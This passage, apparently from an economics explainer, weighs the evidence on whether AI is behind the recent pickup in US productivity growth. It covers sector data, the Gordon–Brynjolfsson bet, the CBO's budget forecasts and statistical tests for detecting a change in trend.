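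Syverson used data through 2025 to compare how much each sector added to national productivity growth with how many of its firms had adopted AI. Sectors with more AI improved more, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with a large improvement and little AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient case is risky with so few sectors. Li, using slightly different years, found that professional services had contributed more than before, but that information, finance and education, which also use a lot of AI, had not.

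Retail and farming led the gains in total factor productivity in 2024, and wholesale trade led in 2025. Retail and wholesale were also prominent in the productivity revival of 1996–2004. Better logistics and more online shopping could have produced the recent gains without generative AI.

The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Growth picked up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released and while investment in AI was still small. Syverson notes that Americans started more businesses and changed jobs more often during the pandemic, which fits the timing better. But he thinks AI could be contributing now, and that this becomes more plausible the longer fast growth lasts.

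In April 2026, 19.8% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to Fleming. If those firms produced a fifth of business output, AI would have to raise their productivity growth by 3.5 points a year to account for the whole increase from 1.5% to 2.2%. That is possible for firms that have rebuilt their work around AI, but Fleming reports that fewer than 6% of large companies outside the technology sector had deeply integrated it in 2025.

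European firms can buy much the same AI tools as American ones, so Europe is a rough comparison. The forecasting firm Capital Economics expects productivity growth in the euro area to remain slow, and notes that most AI spending is in the United States. The gap in productivity growth suggests that access to AI is not enough by itself to raise it, but it is unclear from this comparison whether the American advantage comes from using AI more or from something else.

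### The Gordon–Brynjolfsson bet

Brynjolfsson bet that productivity in US private nonfarm businesses would grow more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon took the other side, citing average growth of only 1.1% a year in the 2010s. Syverson puts that decade's average at about 1.5%. According to *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021), Gordon did expect a small gain from the pandemic because firms had moved work online and reorganized it.

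Ten years of growth at 1.8% would raise output per hour by 19.5%. By the third quarter of 2026, it had already risen by about 15.8%, so growth of only about 3.2% over the remaining 13 quarters, or 1.0% a year, would reach that total. Annual figures imply a similar rate. FRED's data for 2021–25 and its earlier figure for 2020 average 2.2%, so growth in the decade's last four years would need to average about 1.2%.

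Brynjolfsson is clearly ahead. If growth fell to 1.5%, he would still win with an average of about 2.0%. If there were one more year like 2022 and growth were 2.2% in the other remaining years, the average would be almost exactly 1.8%. Revisions could also matter in a close finish, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics recently revised at least five years of its figures for hours worked.

Most of his lead comes from 2023–25, when growth averaged 2.5% a year. Growth averaged only 1.9% a year over 2020–22 because much of the 5.5% jump in 2020 reversed.

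But winning would not show that he was right about AI, because the bet does not depend on what causes the growth. The threshold is also modest. American output per hour has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the Second World War, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), so the 2020s have so far been an average decade. Gordon could lose the bet and still believe that the special century was unrepeatable, and growth near 2% would not be evidence of accelerating returns.

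### AI in the federal budget forecast

In 2025, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected growth in output per hour to settle at 1.5% a year by 2030, as FXStreet's *A Bolder Blend* (2025) reports. According to Luck, the CBO adjusted its main forecast to include some gains from AI for the first time in February 2026.

The CBO estimates that productivity growth 0.1 points a year lower than it assumes would add about $300 billion to federal deficits over ten years. Luck warns that borrowing could be $2.2 trillion higher if the recent gains prove temporary. That corresponds to a shortfall of about 0.7 points a year, so it reflects the loss of the whole pickup, not just the AI adjustment. Bloom (2026), in *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*, argues that federal debt is sustainable only if productivity surges.

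The CBO's change of view is weak evidence that a surge is coming, because forecasters have usually followed recent growth. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports that the CBO raised its ten-year forecast from 1.15% to 2.7% between 1997 and 2001. Private forecasters raised theirs to 2.5% by 2004, just before growth fell to 1.3%. By 2023 they had lowered their forecast to 1.3%, just as growth was picking up.

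### How long it takes to recognize a new trend

Economists at the Cleveland Fed use a statistical model that assumes productivity is in either a slow period, growing by about 1.3% a year, or a fast one, growing by about 3.0%. With only the data available at the time, the model would have detected the changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years. It has also given false alarms, mostly around recessions. In late 2024 it estimated a 41% chance that a fast period had begun.

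Using data through 2025, a similar model in the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) put the chance of a high-growth period at 57% based on output per hour, but only 21% based on utilization-adjusted TFP. The two measures also diverged in 1997, when output per hour gave the more favorable signal and a boom followed. That precedent is a reason not to dismiss the recent gains, though it is only one case.

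Two years of data are enough to detect a change in trend only when the change is large. Suppose growth in a typical year differs from its trend by 1.2 percentage points, and each year's difference is independent of the last. Telling two trends apart with reasonable confidence then takes about (2 × 1.2 ÷ the gap between them)² years. Distinguishing 1.3% growth from 3.0% takes about two years. Distinguishing 1.5% from 2.2%, the rates before and after the pandemic, takes about 12, so figures for output per hour alone might not be enough to confirm the new trend until around 2034.

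A temporary recovery should be easier to rule out. If growth stayed a percentage point above its old rate from 2023 through 2028, Luck's explanation could account for all the extra growth only if firms had started with about 6% more labor than they needed. Two more years of fast growth would therefore be strong evidence against that explanation, especially if utilization stopped rising. To credit AI, economists would also need to see the gains concentrated in the firms and industries that use it most.
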